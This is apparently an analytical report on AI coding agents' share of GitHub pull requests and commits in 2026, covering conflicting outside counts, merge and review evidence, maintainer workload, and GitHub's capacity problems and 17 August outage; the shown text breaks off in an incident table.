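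In an invented example, 90 of 100 new repositories are abandoned after three commits each, while the other 10 are active and have 40 commits each. Five of the active ones have a configuration file, which has no effect on how much work people do. The repositories with the file still average about eight times as many commits as the other 95, 40 compared with about five.

Repository age may widen the gap further. A repository created in October 2025 had almost a year to accumulate commits and a configuration file, while one created in late September 2026 had a few days.

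Agents probably increase the number of commits in some projects, since they can work overnight and on several tasks at once. GitHub could estimate the increase by comparing repositories of the same age that were equally active before some of them added a file. That comparison would still be imperfect, because a team may add the file just before starting a lot of new work.

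## Outside counts of agents' pull requests

Nobody outside GitHub can repeat its count, because most of the pull requests it covers belong to private projects. Outside researchers look for marks left by agents in public projects, and their results for 2026 range from less than 1% to 72%. The lowest and highest figures come from studies that don't count pull requests, which explains much of the spread. But counts of pull requests also differ, and one company's figures vary by almost a factor of two.

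### Amplifying's changing share

Amplifying's index comes closest to GitHub's measure because it covers newly opened pull requests. According to its *Methodology*, Amplifying takes the 1,000 most recent public pull requests, checks each one for an agent mark, and pools its samples from the past seven days. It also calculates the share of pull requests with an agent mark in each of about 30 programming languages.

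| Period in 2026 | What Amplifying examined | Share with an agent mark |
|---|---|---|
| June | The 7,998 most recent public pull requests | 17.4% |
| To 27 September | Samples of recent pull requests | 32.5% |
| October | All public pull requests in 32 languages | 30.1% |
| To 31 October | 1,805 recent pull requests | 21% |
| To 29 November | 1,990 recent pull requests | 17.8% |

The June figure is from Amplifying's *Coding Agents*. The weekly count for Claude Code, which supplies most of the marks, hardly changed between late September and late October, although the three autumn samples, if read as a trend, imply that agents' share of public work fell by almost half in two months. If the number of marked pull requests held steady, unmarked ones would have had to rise by about 80% in five weeks for the share to fall from 32.5% to 21%.

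The samples are probably too short to show a trend. On 31 October, Amplifying counted 207,000 pull requests with Claude Code's mark, or 19.8% of that day's public total. The total was therefore about 1.05 million, or 12 a second. At that rate, 1,000 pull requests arrive in less than a minute and a half. The October sample came from two windows of 1,000 pull requests each, so it covers less than three minutes of activity.

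Chance could move the result by more than the roughly two percentage points either way expected for 1,805 independent pull requests. These aren't independent, because scheduled agents often start on the hour and one account can open dozens of pull requests at once. For example, if one company's nightly job opens 150 of the 1,000 pull requests in a window and agents start 21% of the rest, the agents' share is 33%. The hour also affects the result because it determines which continents are at work.

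All three autumn samples ended on a weekend, so the day of the week doesn't explain the differences. Weekend samples may overstate agents' usual share, though, because people presumably open fewer pull requests then, while Claude Code's count barely changes.

September's 32.5% is the most doubtful figure because, unlike the other two samples, it can't be checked against a full-day count. Amplifying counted Claude Code's share for all of 31 October at 19.8%, close to the October sample's 19.4%. Its full count for 30 November was 17.5%, compared with 16.9% in the late-November sample.

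The 30.1% for October covers a whole month, so a burst of a few minutes can't distort it. But it leaves out projects whose main language is not among the 32, and it relies on estimates. Amplifying warns that its estimates in the millions can vary by 30% to 40% between measurements. An error of 30% in the number of marked pull requests would move this share up or down by nine points.

In Amplifying's daily counts, the six agents covered had about 266,000 marked pull requests on 31 October, or 25% of the public total. Agents other than Claude Code account for 5.6 percentage points of that, compared with 1.6 in the sample. Much of the difference comes from Codex, whose count is an estimate. These data support only a rough range for October, between a fifth and a third of public pull requests.

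### When Copilot and Jules almost disappeared

The November edition of Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) gives about 12,000 pull requests a week for Copilot's cloud agent and 23,000 for Jules, Google's coding agent. The December edition (2026) gives 170 a week for Copilot's cloud agent and 9 for Jules.

This is almost certainly a break in the measurement. Otherwise, two companies' agents would have lost nearly all their public users within the same four weeks, just after GitHub made cloud sessions easier to start. Devin, which Amplifying also counts through its own account, rose 39% over the same period. The December edition still calls the Copilot decline real and Jules a "quiet riser", but its commentary is mostly the November text with new numbers.

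GitHub's search results can change even when the way people work doesn't. GitHub's *Copilot-authored pull requests now included in author searches* (2026) announced in June that a search for a developer's pull requests would also return those Copilot had opened for her. The new dashboard lists the author as the developer "with Copilot". A researcher who used such a search to count human work would now count some of Copilot's too. GitHub said similar changes would follow, and one of them may have hidden Copilot from Amplifying's queries, although that wouldn't explain the results for Jules.

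Amplifying has had this problem before. In November 2025 one of its signals for Codex stopped working, and Codex seemed to vanish until the company found a replacement. Copilot and Jules together had less than 2% of the marked pull requests in October, so their disappearance lowers the overall share by less than half a percentage point.

### New projects and established ones

Agents' share of pull requests is much smaller in counts that concentrate on important, long-lived projects. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) covers about a million repositories that the Open Source Security Foundation considers critical. In those repositories, the share of pull requests with an agent as co-author rose from 2% in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026. In Amplifying's June sample of all public projects, agents' share was 17.4%.

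In a scan of 5,682 repositories behind the most widely used software packages, the share of commits with an explicit agent mark rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. RedMonk, which counted commits in fifteen large projects during the first half of 2026, found less than 1%.

The scan also tested whether the choice of projects or the method of detection mattered more. It found agents in 0.54% of commits when it used RedMonk's two kinds of mark on RedMonk's fifteen projects. Adding two more kinds of mark raised the share to 1.05%. Keeping only RedMonk's marks but switching to the larger set of packages raised it from 0.54% to 3.57%. Many of those packages come from smaller and newer projects, often run by companies.

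New projects seem much more likely to use agents than older ones. In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes and colleagues examined 128,018 projects with at least 10 stars, 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code, and estimated that 22% to 29% had used an agent by 21 February 2026. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) then applied the same method to 12,794 projects created after August 2025 in *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*. By early April, at least 72% of the new projects showed traces of an agent, compared with 26% of the older ones. The median share of marked commits was close to 30% in the new projects, compared with 10% in the older ones.

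GitHub's count includes every new project, however small, and a person who starts one with an agent has no established habits or colleagues to consider. Many new projects are also tools for AI agents, and people who build such tools are more likely than most to use an agent. It is therefore unsurprising that GitHub reports a higher share than researchers who study widely used software.

Three studies from the autumn help show how the choice of projects affects the figures, though none gives a newer share of pull requests. *Methodological Harness in Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) covers 116,211 repositories with agent activity, only 2.4% of which were popular. Of the popular repositories, 65% had at least one of the mechanisms for directing agents that the study looked for, compared with an estimated 22% of all the repositories. Looking only at popular projects can therefore give a figure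 that is too high or too low, depending on the question.

*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) covers all 22,854 public repositories that had at least 1,000 stars and met its other criteria on 16 October. It examines instruction files, which don't show how much a project uses agents. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) used branch names, labels, and commit and pull request authors to find 22,932 Java repositories with at least one possible contribution from an agent. It included only projects with such a contribution, so it can't show how common agents are among Java projects in general.

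### Pull requests, commits and projects

The unit counted can change a result as much as the choice of projects. In the critical packages in July, 5.32% of commits had an agent mark, but 15.4% of the repositories active that month had at least one such commit.

The share of projects that use agents can be much larger than the share of commits that agents write. Suppose ten projects have 100 commits each, and agents wrote a single commit in each of three projects. Then 30% of the projects use agents, but agents wrote 0.3% of the commits. The *Agentic Much?* figures are shares of projects, so it is a coincidence that they are close to some of Amplifying's results.

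| Count | What it covers | Unit | Date in 2026 | How it finds agents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | All projects, public and private | Opened pull requests | September | Undisclosed | Over 40% |
| Amplifying | Public projects | Opened pull requests | October | Public marks | 21% to 30% |
| AI World | About 1 million critical repositories | Pull requests | May | Agents named as co-authors | 10% |
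| Scan of critical packages | 5,682 repositories | Commits | July | Four kinds of explicit mark | 5.32% |
| Robbes and colleagues, older projects | 127,670 projects | Projects with any trace | April | Files, commits and pull requests | 26% to 33% |
| Robbes and colleagues, new projects | 12,794 projects | Projects with any trace | April | Files, commits and pull requests | 72% to 76% |

A share of commits can't be converted into a share of pull requests either, because the two counts detect different agents. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million repositories for marked commits and compared the results with AIDev, a large collection of agents' pull requests. Codex had the most pull requests but hardly any marked commits, while Claude Code had the most commits among the agents they compared but few pull requests. Counting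 pull requests missed 79% of the projects whose commits showed use of Claude Code.

Those data are mostly from 2025, and Claude Code has since taken the lead in Amplifying's count of pull requests. Some of that growth may come from existing Claude Code users who began letting it open pull requests, which would raise GitHub's figure without any new users.

### Marks that are missing

Marks that identify a pull request as an agent's are rarely wrong. Robbes and colleagues checked 398 pull requests that their method had attributed to agents and found one clear mistake. Nearly all errors are agents' pull requests that get counted as people's because they carry no mark.

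In the February data, only 61% of the projects with signs of an agent's files also had a marked commit. Some of the rest may have set up an agent and hardly used it, but others must have turned the marks off or committed the agent's work by hand. For their upper estimate, Robbes and colleagues assumed that 61% of the agent-using projects without such files also had a marked commit. They found marked commits in 11.5% of all projects without such files, so they estimated that 18.9% of them used agents (11.5 divided by 0.61). They acknowledge that the assumption is a guess.

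Copilot's cloud agent is listed as the author of its commits, but Claude Code is usually only a co-author. Researchers who search only for commits authored by agents' accounts will therefore find Copilot's but miss most of Claude Code's. Khosravani and Mockus found 850,157 Claude Code commits up to the autumn of 2025, and that kind of search would have returned 3.3% of them.

Amplifying tracks 34 agents but can't detect any public mark from 12 of them, including Gemini CLI and Windsurf. Some other agents have changed how they sign commits. Cursor signed almost none before February 2026 and about a million a month afterward, but part of that increase came from a change of settings. The scan of critical packages may also miss marks that squash merges removed.

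Amplifying's numbers suggest that many agents go undetected. In June, Claude Code had 455,000 marked pull requests a week, or 13.2% of the sample, which implies a total of 3.4 million public pull requests a week. In late November it had 1.9 million, or 16.9%, which implies a total of 11.2 million. After subtracting marked agents and dependency bots, the remaining pull requests grew from about 2.4 million a week to 8.4 million.

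People can hardly have more than tripled their work in five months. The estimates may exaggerate the rise, but even if June's total was really 40% higher and November's 40% lower, the remainder still grew by half. Unmarked agents are a likely cause of this growth and of the similar rise in GitHub's own totals.

### Private projects

Amplifying's figures also show that outsiders can see only a small share of GitHub's pull requests. At the rate of 31 October, developers and agents would open about 31 million public pull requests a month, and at the late-November rate about 48 million. GitHub's total for September was somewhat below 275 million, so public projects probably accounted for between 10% and 20% of it.

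The 40% therefore mainly reflects private projects. If 31 million of 275 million pull requests were public and agents started 21% of those, agents would need to have started 42% of the private ones for the overall share to reach 40%. If 48 million were public, agents would need to have started 44% of the private ones.

GitHub and Amplifying could both be right if agents are about twice as common in private projects as in public ones. That is plausible, because companies pay for agents and tell their staff to use them, and many people build small private programs. But private projects also include old company systems with strict rules, where agents may be less common.

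The only outside count from company repositories is too old to help. Jellyfish's *How Prevalent is Autonomous Agent Use?*, which is undated but evidently from 2025, covered nearly five million merged pull requests from more than 600 companies. Fewer than 0.2% showed signs of an autonomous agent. Jellyfish counted a pull request only if an agent had opened it, merged it or authored one of its commits, which excluded code that Claude or Copilot wrote but a developer committed. The low figure shows how recent the change is and how much a strict definition can exclude.

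### Whose agents the public marks show

Amplifying, which tracks six agents each week, counted 1.6 million marked pull requests from Claude Code in the last full week of October, 76% of the total. Codex had 334,000, Cursor 128,000, Jules 27,000, Copilot's cloud agent 13,000 and Devin 9,000. Claude Code's lead is recent. In August, Amplifying counted 514,000 a week.

Copilot's small count understates its use because the count leaves out private projects and most work in an editor or terminal. Amplifying reports that Copilot has 4.7 million paid seats and concludes that the public count has little to do with the size of the business.

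Copilot does much better in the critical packages, where it accounts for 28% of the tools that developers named in marked commits, compared with 57% for Claude Code. More than half of Copilot's commits seem to come from Microsoft's own projects, so these figures don't fairly represent the market either. They do show how strongly an agent's rank depends on whose projects a researcher chooses.

Private projects alone could hardly put Copilot's cloud agent near the top of GitHub's count. The agent starts 13,000 public pull requests a week, or about 56,000 a month. It would have needed about 200 times as many to start even a tenth of September's 110 million, but GitHub as a whole has perhaps five to ten times as many pull requests as its public projects. If Copilot started a large part of the 110 million, most of those pull requests must have come from the agents on developers' own computers.

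### What GitHub could publish

The data give no reason to think that GitHub's 40% is too high. Differences in project type and in what is counted are enough to explain why the counts of critical software are so low, but not the gap between GitHub and Amplifying, which both count newly opened pull requests in projects of every kind. Sampling hours can account for a good part of Amplifying's swings, but its whole-month figure is still ten points below GitHub's. The remaining explanations are private projects and unmarked agents. Outsiders can't tell how much each contributes because they don't have the internal records that GitHub can use.

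GitHub could distinguish between these explanations by publishing the September share for public projects alone. If it were also about 40%, outside researchers would know they are missing many of the agents GitHub detects in those projects. If it were 20% to 30%, the difference would come from private projects, and Amplifying's marks would be a fairly good guide to agents' pull requests in public ones.

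The wider claim, that 40% is a minimum, needs other evidence. GitHub would have to describe the signals it uses and say how many pull requests it identified from each. It would also have to check a random sample of pull requests with the developers who opened them, including some in which it had detected no agent. If GitHub also recounted March using September's method and broke the figures down by agent and project age, it could show how much of the rise from 17% came from new users, new projects or better detection.

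## Review, merging and later changes to agents' code

These counts don't show what happened to pull requests after they were opened. A project may merge an agent's fix within a minute, ask for changes, ignore it, or merge it and revert it a month later.

Researchers use several measures to track what happens to agents' code. The merge rate is the number of merged pull requests divided by the number opened, though some researchers leave out those still open, which raises the rate. Human review normally means a person other than the author looked at the change. Time to merge is the time between opening a pull request and merging it. Churn is the share of the code that people or agents rewrite soon afterwards, while survival is the share of added lines that remain unchanged. A revert undoes the whole change.

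A high merge rate can mean good work or no human review. Suppose two teams each merge 90 of 100 pull requests from agents. On one team, a colleague reads all of them, sends 30 back for corrections and rejects 10. On the other, a script merges the 90 that pass the automated checks.

*GitHub's agents refactor its code. Humans merged 79%* (2026), a post by Hyrax, which sells code review, describes an agent that moves misplaced functions to the right file in GitHub's own code base. A person had to approve each change, and people merged 112 of the 142 it proposed. The changes were very small, which probably raised the merge rate.

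### What projects merge and reject

Most of the detailed evidence comes from AIDev, the collection of agents' pull requests, and covers December 2024 to July 2025. Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, looked at 33,596 of these pull requests, all in projects with more than 100 stars. The projects had merged 71% of them. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, compared the same pull requests with 4,027 from people and checked whether merged changes were reverted within 90 days.

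| Author | Pull requests | Merged | Median lines changed | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 21,799 | 83% | 63 | 6.1% |
| Copilot | 4,970 | 43% | 76 | 12.5% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 54% | 61 | 14.5% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65% | 96 | 11.4% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59% | 495 | 10.5% |
| People | 4,027 | 76% | 52 | 11.5% |

Codex largely determines the overall merge rate, as projects merged only 51% of the other agents' pull requests. But the agents' rates aren't directly comparable, because Copilot could open a draft pull request on its own, while Codex opened one only after a person approved. Failed attempts therefore lowered Copilot's merge rate, but with Codex they might never have become pull requests.

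Projects merged 84% of agents' documentation changes, 64% of their bug fixes and 55% of their attempts to make code faster. Each additional failed check was associated with about 15% lower odds of a merge.

Ehsani and colleagues also examined 600 rejected pull requests to find out why they failed, although 38 were no longer available. Nobody had meaningfully engaged with 228 of the pull requests. Another 142 duplicated other work, and 99 failed the project's build or tests. Reviewers had identified wrong or incomplete code in only 34.

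A rejection is weak evidence of bad code. A developer who assigns one bug to three agents and keeps the best fix rejects two pull requests even if all three fixes work. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a study that found clear agent failure in only 35.7% of rejected pull requests. A lack of response doesn't show that the code was good either, because a maintainer may have glanced at it and decided it didn't deserve a reply.

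In *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) also used AIDev, comparing 24,014 merged pull requests from agents with 5,081 from people. They measured the changes themselves, not review or later rewriting. They found that people's pull requests touched more files, removed more code and usually had more commits than agents' did.

This is not enough to conclude that agents make smaller changes. In Kraishan's table of the same collection, every agent's median change is larger than the human median. Ogenrwot and Businge's totals average 18 commits per agent pull request and fewer than five per human one, so a few agent pull requests with enormous numbers of commits may be distorting the average. The result seems to depend on which pull requests researchers keep and how they summarise them.

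The agents' descriptions matched their code about as well as people's did, or slightly better. That helps a reviewer get started, but a similarity score can't show whether a fix described as "handles leap years" correctly treats 2100 as a non-leap year.

### Who looks before the merge

Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, sampled a much wider range of projects. The 111,969 public pull requests in their sample date from June to August 2025 and come from Codex, Claude Code, Copilot, Jules, Devin and people. Three quarters of the Codex pull requests were in projects with no stars, compared with 40.5% of those by people.

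In this sample, projects merged pull requests from Claude Code and Codex more often than those from people, and those from Copilot and Devin less often. The median human pull request took about 24 minutes to merge, and the median Codex one took half a minute. That is too short for a proper review, but the developer may have read the change in Codex before opening the pull request. In small projects, a pull request is often just a way to move an agent's work into the code.

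Pull requests took longer in popular projects, where the median was about 10 hours for both humans and Copilot, but Copilot's merge rate was 27 percentage points lower than humans'. Maintainers may therefore have spent similar effort on Copilot's work and got less out of it.

More recently, Amplifying sampled 268 merged agent pull requests from 30 July to 28 August 2026, in projects that belonged to an organisation or had at least ten stars. A person other than the author had reviewed 44% of them. Nearly all of Cursor's and Copilot's had a reviewer, while most of Codex's and Devin's did not. The median time to merge was 1.8 hours for Devin's reviewed pull requests and 20 minutes for its unreviewed ones.

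If the 268 pull requests were independent, the 44% would have a margin of error of about six points either way, and the rate for an agent with 40 of them would have a margin of about 15 points. Pull requests from the same project aren't independent, so the real margins are wider. The sample is large enough to support "about half" and a large gap between Cursor and Codex, but not to rank agents with similar rates.

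Amplifying also gives merge rates for recent pull requests with a final outcome: 91.1% for Claude Code, 84.7% for Codex and 67.6% for Copilot. It suggests that agents whose work passes review are more likely to include tests. Its figures don't fit this well, since Codex is one of the least reviewed agents but changed a test file in 69% of its merged pull requests, the highest share listed.

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging trend in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged agent pull requests in their sample of public projects had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for people's pull requests.

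That seems to contradict Amplifying's figure of 56% without a reviewer, but the result depends heavily on who counts as one. Agarwal and colleagues found that for 40.1% of agents' pull requests, only the developer who had started the agent examined the work. If both of their figures applied to the same pull requests, about 54% would have had no independent reviewer, which is close to Amplifying's result. They acknowledge that the choice of whether to count that developer as a reviewer can reverse the comparison with people's pull requests. They also cite a study in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time.

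A developer's check of her own agent's work is useful because she knows what she asked for and didn't write the code. But if she forgot about 2100 when she described the bug, she may well forget it again when she reads the fix.

### How long the code lasts

Popescu and colleagues measured code survival and churn in 1,560 commits from each agent and from people, all from merged pull requests, after three days, one week and three weeks. Close to half of people's commits still had every added line after three days. At every interval, the share was lower for every agent than for people. Agents' commits also had higher churn, especially Claude Code's, and most of the rewriting happened in the first few days.

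The differences were small, with an effect size for survival between 0.05 and 0.14. An effect size of 0.14 means that in random pairs of one agent commit and one human commit, the human commit has the higher survival rate 14 percentage points more often than the agent commit does.

The measure also counts every rewritten line equally, whether the change fixes a bug or only reformats the line. It counts changes from the agent's first commit rather than from the merge, so some of the churn may be corrections that a reviewer asked for before merging, which would be a sign of careful review.

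Kraishan concluded, more favourably, that none of the five agents in AIDev created more follow-up work per changed line than people did. Claude Code seemed to do best, with a median of 0.5 later commits per 100 changed lines, compared with 5.3 for people. But dividing by changed lines makes large changes look better. Three later commits is 0.6 per 100 lines for a 495-line change, the median size for Claude Code, and 5.8 for a 52-line change, the median size for people. This difference in size could explain nearly the whole gap.

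The revert rates avoid that problem. Developers reverted Codex's work about half as often as people's, and Devin's somewhat more often than people's. The revert rates for the other three agents did not differ significantly from the rate for people. Kraishan counted a pull request as reverted if a later commit to its most-changed file had a message that suggested a revert. That method misses rewrites whose commit messages don't suggest a revert, and it may count reverts of someone else's change to the same file.

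Codex had the fewest reverts even though only 5.4% of its pull requests had any review record. Developers may have checked the work beforehand or given Codex easier tasks. Fewer people may also notice faults in projects where nobody reviews the code.

The two studies are compatible, because agents' code may need slightly more touching up in the first weeks without developers having to undo it more often. Neither study is recent enough to settle the question for 2026. All of the code dates from August 2025 or earlier, so it predates every model in Copilot Fusion's known pool. Claude Code, which now leads the public counts, supplied only 459 of Kraishan's pull requests.

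### The maintainers' complaint

Open-source maintainers object that a stranger can use an agent to produce a plausible change in minutes, at almost no cost, but a volunteer then has to spend an evening checking whether it is any good. Vincent Schmalbach, a software developer, cites Kyverno, a security tool whose maintainers received 20 pull requests in 15 minutes. At 20 minutes each, reviewing them would take nearly seven hours.

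Better agents don't necessarily solve this. If 18 of the 20 changes are correct, the maintainer still has to read all 20 to find the two that aren't, and those two may look as polished as the rest. A newcomer who spent a weekend on a careful fix waits in the same queue. Maintainers have traditionally put up with weak first contributions because explaining the problems could turn a beginner into a colleague. A contributor who just pastes the explanation into an agent doesn't learn from it.

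Most agents' pull requests don't impose on strangers like this, since so many are in projects with no stars. But in 2025, about 10% of Claude Code's pull requests went to projects with at least 100 stars. If that share still held in late November, nearly 200,000 of its 1.9 million marked pull requests a week would have gone to such projects, though many would have come from the projects' own developers.

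GitHub has accepted much of the complaint. *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source*, its February 2026 post, described controls that let maintainers accept pull requests only from collaborators or turn them off. In April, GitHub added a "Low Quality" label for hidden comments and began showing each contributor's role in the list of pull requests (GitHub, 2026).

On 17 June, GitHub (2026) introduced the main tool, which lets maintainers limit how many pull requests a person without write access can have open in a repository. Someone who reaches the limit must close or merge one before opening another. Maintainers can exempt people they trust, and drafts don't count. An agent's pull requests count towards the limit of the person using it, according to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*. Since August, organisations have been able to set a limit for all their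 repositories, as GitHub's *Set pull request limits at the organization level* (2026) explains.

An AutoGPT maintainer says the limits have made his team want to review pull requests again, and a Homebrew maintainer says the limits keep the volume manageable. GitHub chose these testimonials and gives no figures on how much the limits reduced the queues. A cap on each repository also doesn't stop someone from sending two pull requests to each of a hundred projects. GitHub acknowledges this and says it is exploring controls that work across repositories.

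Some projects set rules for contributors instead. Kubernetes, which runs software across many servers, requires that contributors who use AI test, understand and explain the change, and answer review comments themselves. This shifts some of the work back to the contributor, but a maintainer still has to check whether the rule was followed.

Another reply is that agents' work has become more acceptable. Claude Code's merge rate is 91% in Amplifying's recent figures, up from 59% in AIDev, and Copilot's is 68%, up from 43%. Much of the increase could come from differences in method, because Amplifying leaves out pull requests that are still open and AIDev's figures cover only popular projects. In the wider sample from mid-2025, projects were already merging Claude Code's work more often than people's. Agents have probably improved, since the models have, but it's unclear from these merge rates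 by how much.

### Agents reviewing agents

Automated review could reduce maintainers' workload, and GitHub sells it as part of Copilot. The worry is that one agent writes a change, another approves it, and no person understands what went into the product.

Suppose an agent fixes the leap-year bug but treats 2100 as a leap year, and also writes a test that expects the calendar to accept 29 February 2100. The test passes. A reviewing agent that compares the code with the test finds that they agree. If it runs on the same model, it may make the same mistake. The reviewer needs to check the code against an outside source, such as the calendar rules or a test that a person wrote.

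Human reviewers often supply that kind of knowledge. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, analysed 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests, with data up to the end of September 2026. At least 6.5% named existing code outside the change, such as a function the agent should have used. These comments were more common in larger repositories, but the pattern was similar for people's pull requests, so there is little sign that agents need this help much more than people do. A reviewing agent can search the repository for existing functions, though it may not know which one the team prefers.

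Farrag also cites a study in which comments from AI reviewers led to changes less often than comments from people did. The AI comments may have been worse, or developers may have taken them less seriously.

Whether automated review makes a project safer depends on what it replaces. In a hypothetical example, a team receives 60 pull requests a week, six of them faulty, and has time to read 20. Its reviewers catch 70% of the faulty pull requests they read.

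| Review | Faults merged per week |
|---|---|
| People read 20 at random | 4.6 |
| An AI reviewer that catches half the faults checks all 60, then people read 20 | 2.3 |
| The same AI reviewer, with no people | 3.0 |
| An AI reviewer that catches a fifth of the faults, with no people | 4.8 |

Adding the AI reviewer helps even if it is mediocre, as long as people keep reading as carefully as before, but replacing people with it helps only if it is good enough. *ReviewBench* (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026) presents GitHub's open benchmark for AI reviewers, which uses representative pull requests from the platform. A team could use a benchmark like this to estimate which row of the table applies to it, but should also test the reviewer on its own past bugs.

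Code review catches faults and spreads knowledge of the code through a team. Even a perfect AI reviewer wouldn't spread that knowledge by itself. Agarwal and colleagues built a theory of AI's effect on review from thousands of blog posts and forum threads. They conclude that the effect depends on the team's expertise and how it organises review. This is a hypothesis to test, because their sources are opinions, but it fits the large differences in review between agents and between projects.

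### Completed work or more code

At Universe, Parikh said, "Completed work, not more code, is the output that matters." The evidence on merging and review supports him, since an agent's draft may duplicate another, wait unread or need rewriting within days. In *Beyond code generation*, a GitHub guide published the following week, Liffen and Holleran (2026) similarly say that writing code has become faster but the work around it hasn't.

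GitHub mostly publishes counts of activity. The title of its Octoverse report announces record commits and pushes, and the best-known figure, the 40%, is the share of pull requests started by AI agents. As EconoTimes points out, these figures don't measure whether the software is good or useful.

The count of 1.3 billion merged pull requests comes closest to measuring completed work, since a person or an automated rule accepted each one. But pull requests can be merged carelessly. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a study of 1,210 merged bug fixes, which found that a merge is a weak indicator of the code's quality afterwards.

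GitHub has the records to publish better figures for pull requests with and without a detected agent: the share that an independent person reviewed before the merge, the share that developers reverted within 90 days, and how often people reopened the linked issue. A quickly merged fix is incomplete if a customer finds in March that the calendar still rejects 29 February.

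## The load on GitHub and its new Git system

Even a rejected pull request uses GitHub's storage, network and computing time, and so do the commits and test runs behind it. According to the Octoverse report, developers and agents made 34.3 billion commits in the year to 30 September 2026, up from 12.9 billion the year before. They pushed 17.9 billion times and merged 1.3 billion pull requests, and GitHub Actions ran 45.4 billion jobs.

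Much of the growth came at the end, with 7.38 billion commits in September alone, more than a fifth of the year's total. *一个月73.8亿次提交！GitHub被AI代码挤爆，增配400万核还不够* (2026), a summary of GitHub's engineering posts by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, gives growth rates for the other measures.

| Measure | Year to 30 September | September | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | 34.3 billion | 7.38 billion | more than 5 times |
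| Pushes | 17.9 billion | 3.35 billion | 4.9 times |
| Actions | 45.4 billion jobs | 3.26 billion runs | more than 4 times |
| Merged pull requests | 1.3 billion | not stated | nearly 4 times |

The two Actions figures must be in different units. The yearly total averages 3.8 billion jobs a month, which is more than September's figure, even though September was far busier than most of the year. One run can contain several jobs, so September's figure probably counts whole runs.

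GitHub's commit counts are also inconsistent. In GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026), chief technology officer Vlad Fedorov wrote that monthly commits had grown from 1.4 billion in April to 2.9 billion. If no month up to April exceeded 1.4 billion and no month from May to August exceeded 2.9 billion, the eleven months before September total at most 21.4 billion. According to Octoverse's totals, those months had 26.9 billion. Fedorov was evidently counting something narrower, so the two sources don't show that commits more than doubled between August and September. The 14-fold growth mentioned in Latent Space's *GitHub's plan for Agents* (2026), an interview with GitHub's chief operating officer, matches neither count.

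### Why an agent is a heavier user than a person

Merges grew more slowly than commits partly because a failed attempt leaves commits, pushes and test runs behind but no merge.

GitHub's engineers say that agents commit after almost every step, 新智元 reports. To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose a developer fixes the leap-year bug herself with two commits and pushes each one. Each push starts a test run with four jobs, and each job fetches its own copy of the code, so GitHub serves eight copies. If she instead gives the bug to three agents at once, and each pushes eight small commits one at a time, their 24 pushes start 24 test runs and GitHub serves 96 copies, although she still merges only one fix.

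Some Hacker News commenters objected that commits overstate the load, since GitHub handles them only when somebody pushes. Others replied that a push with 100 commits is more work than a push with one. The dispute matters less because pushes grew almost as fast as commits. In September there were about 2.2 commits per push, compared with at most 2.1 a year earlier.

These totals don't include fetches. In August the busiest repository on GitHub received about a billion requests, or roughly 370 a second on average. The monitoring company Datadog built its own mirror to supply code to its automated tests, which handles more than 100 million Git requests a week. Datadog's tests would need many copies of the code even without agents, but every extra attempt by an agent adds to this kind of load.

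Some of GitHub's work grows faster than the number of pushes. GitHub's *Stretching Spokes* (2017) explained that whenever someone pushed to a project's main branch, GitHub computed a test merge for every active pull request aimed at that branch. If GitHub still works this way, a project with four times as many merges into its main branch and four times as many open pull requests would need sixteen times as many test merges.

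Agents also create many small repositories and then hardly use them. As *git at any scale* points out, GitHub keeps several copies of each, so a thousand abandoned repositories need several thousand mostly idle copies. That analysis comes from Cursor, which now sells a rival to GitHub's code hosting.

### The outage of 17 August

On Monday 17 August, GitHub had an outage that lasted most of the working day in the United States. It disrupted the website, logins, pull requests, issues, Actions and Copilot. Fedorov gives the duration as 7 hours and 47 minutes, while GitHub (2026), in its availability report for August, gives it as 7 hours and 35 minutes, starting at 13:40 UTC.

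The problem began when traffic reached a new peak at GitHub's Central US data centre. Requests there pass through load balancers, machines that spread them across many servers. A sidecar, a helper program that handles a service's network connections, reached its limit on simultaneous requests. GitHub's software should have added capacity, but its scaling rules monitored the main service and not the sidecar.

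Requests backed up until several load balancers ran out of network connections. Many services checked users' identities through those machines, so a fault in one data centre spread to products that had little else in common. At the worst point, more than half of the requests to GitHub failed, according to a GitHub chart that 新智元 reproduced.

A bug then slowed recovery. Some client programs retried too often after errors, which sent more traffic to the login system. If half of all requests fail and clients immediately retry each failed request up to three times, the servers receive almost 1.9 times the original traffic. Engineers moved traffic to another data centre, shut down the overloaded load-balancer processes and blocked the requests that triggered the retries. Most services then recovered quickly, though Copilot's login service took longer.

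GitHub's outage also affected the automations and cloud agents of Cursor, a rival product, for six hours and six minutes, according to Cursor's status page. Cursor had launched its own code hosting service the same day.

Fedorov called the outage a capacity failure and said growth in commits explained the pressure on GitHub's systems but didn't excuse what happened. GitHub's own evidence supports this account. The peak triggered the outage, but the systems might have handled it with correct scaling rules, and the retry bug was GitHub's fault regardless of traffic.

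GitHub has not published a breakdown of that day's requests, so agents' share of the peak is unknown. The timing suggests that people still contributed to it. The outage started in the morning on the US east coast and the afternoon in Europe, and GitHub's chart of daily Actions runs dips every week. But many of the requests during working hours come from agents that people have just started, so the timing doesn't show how much of the load came directly from people.

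### Incidents from April to October

August had four other incidents, and their causes were quite different.

| Date | Duration | What failed | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 August | 10 h 42 min | Actions | A routine update removed some capacity from services already near their limit |
| 17 August | 7 h 35 min | Most of GitHub | A traffic peak and a component that did not scale |
| 20 August | 9 h 54 min | Status of cloud agent tasks | A cloud provider's regional database outage |
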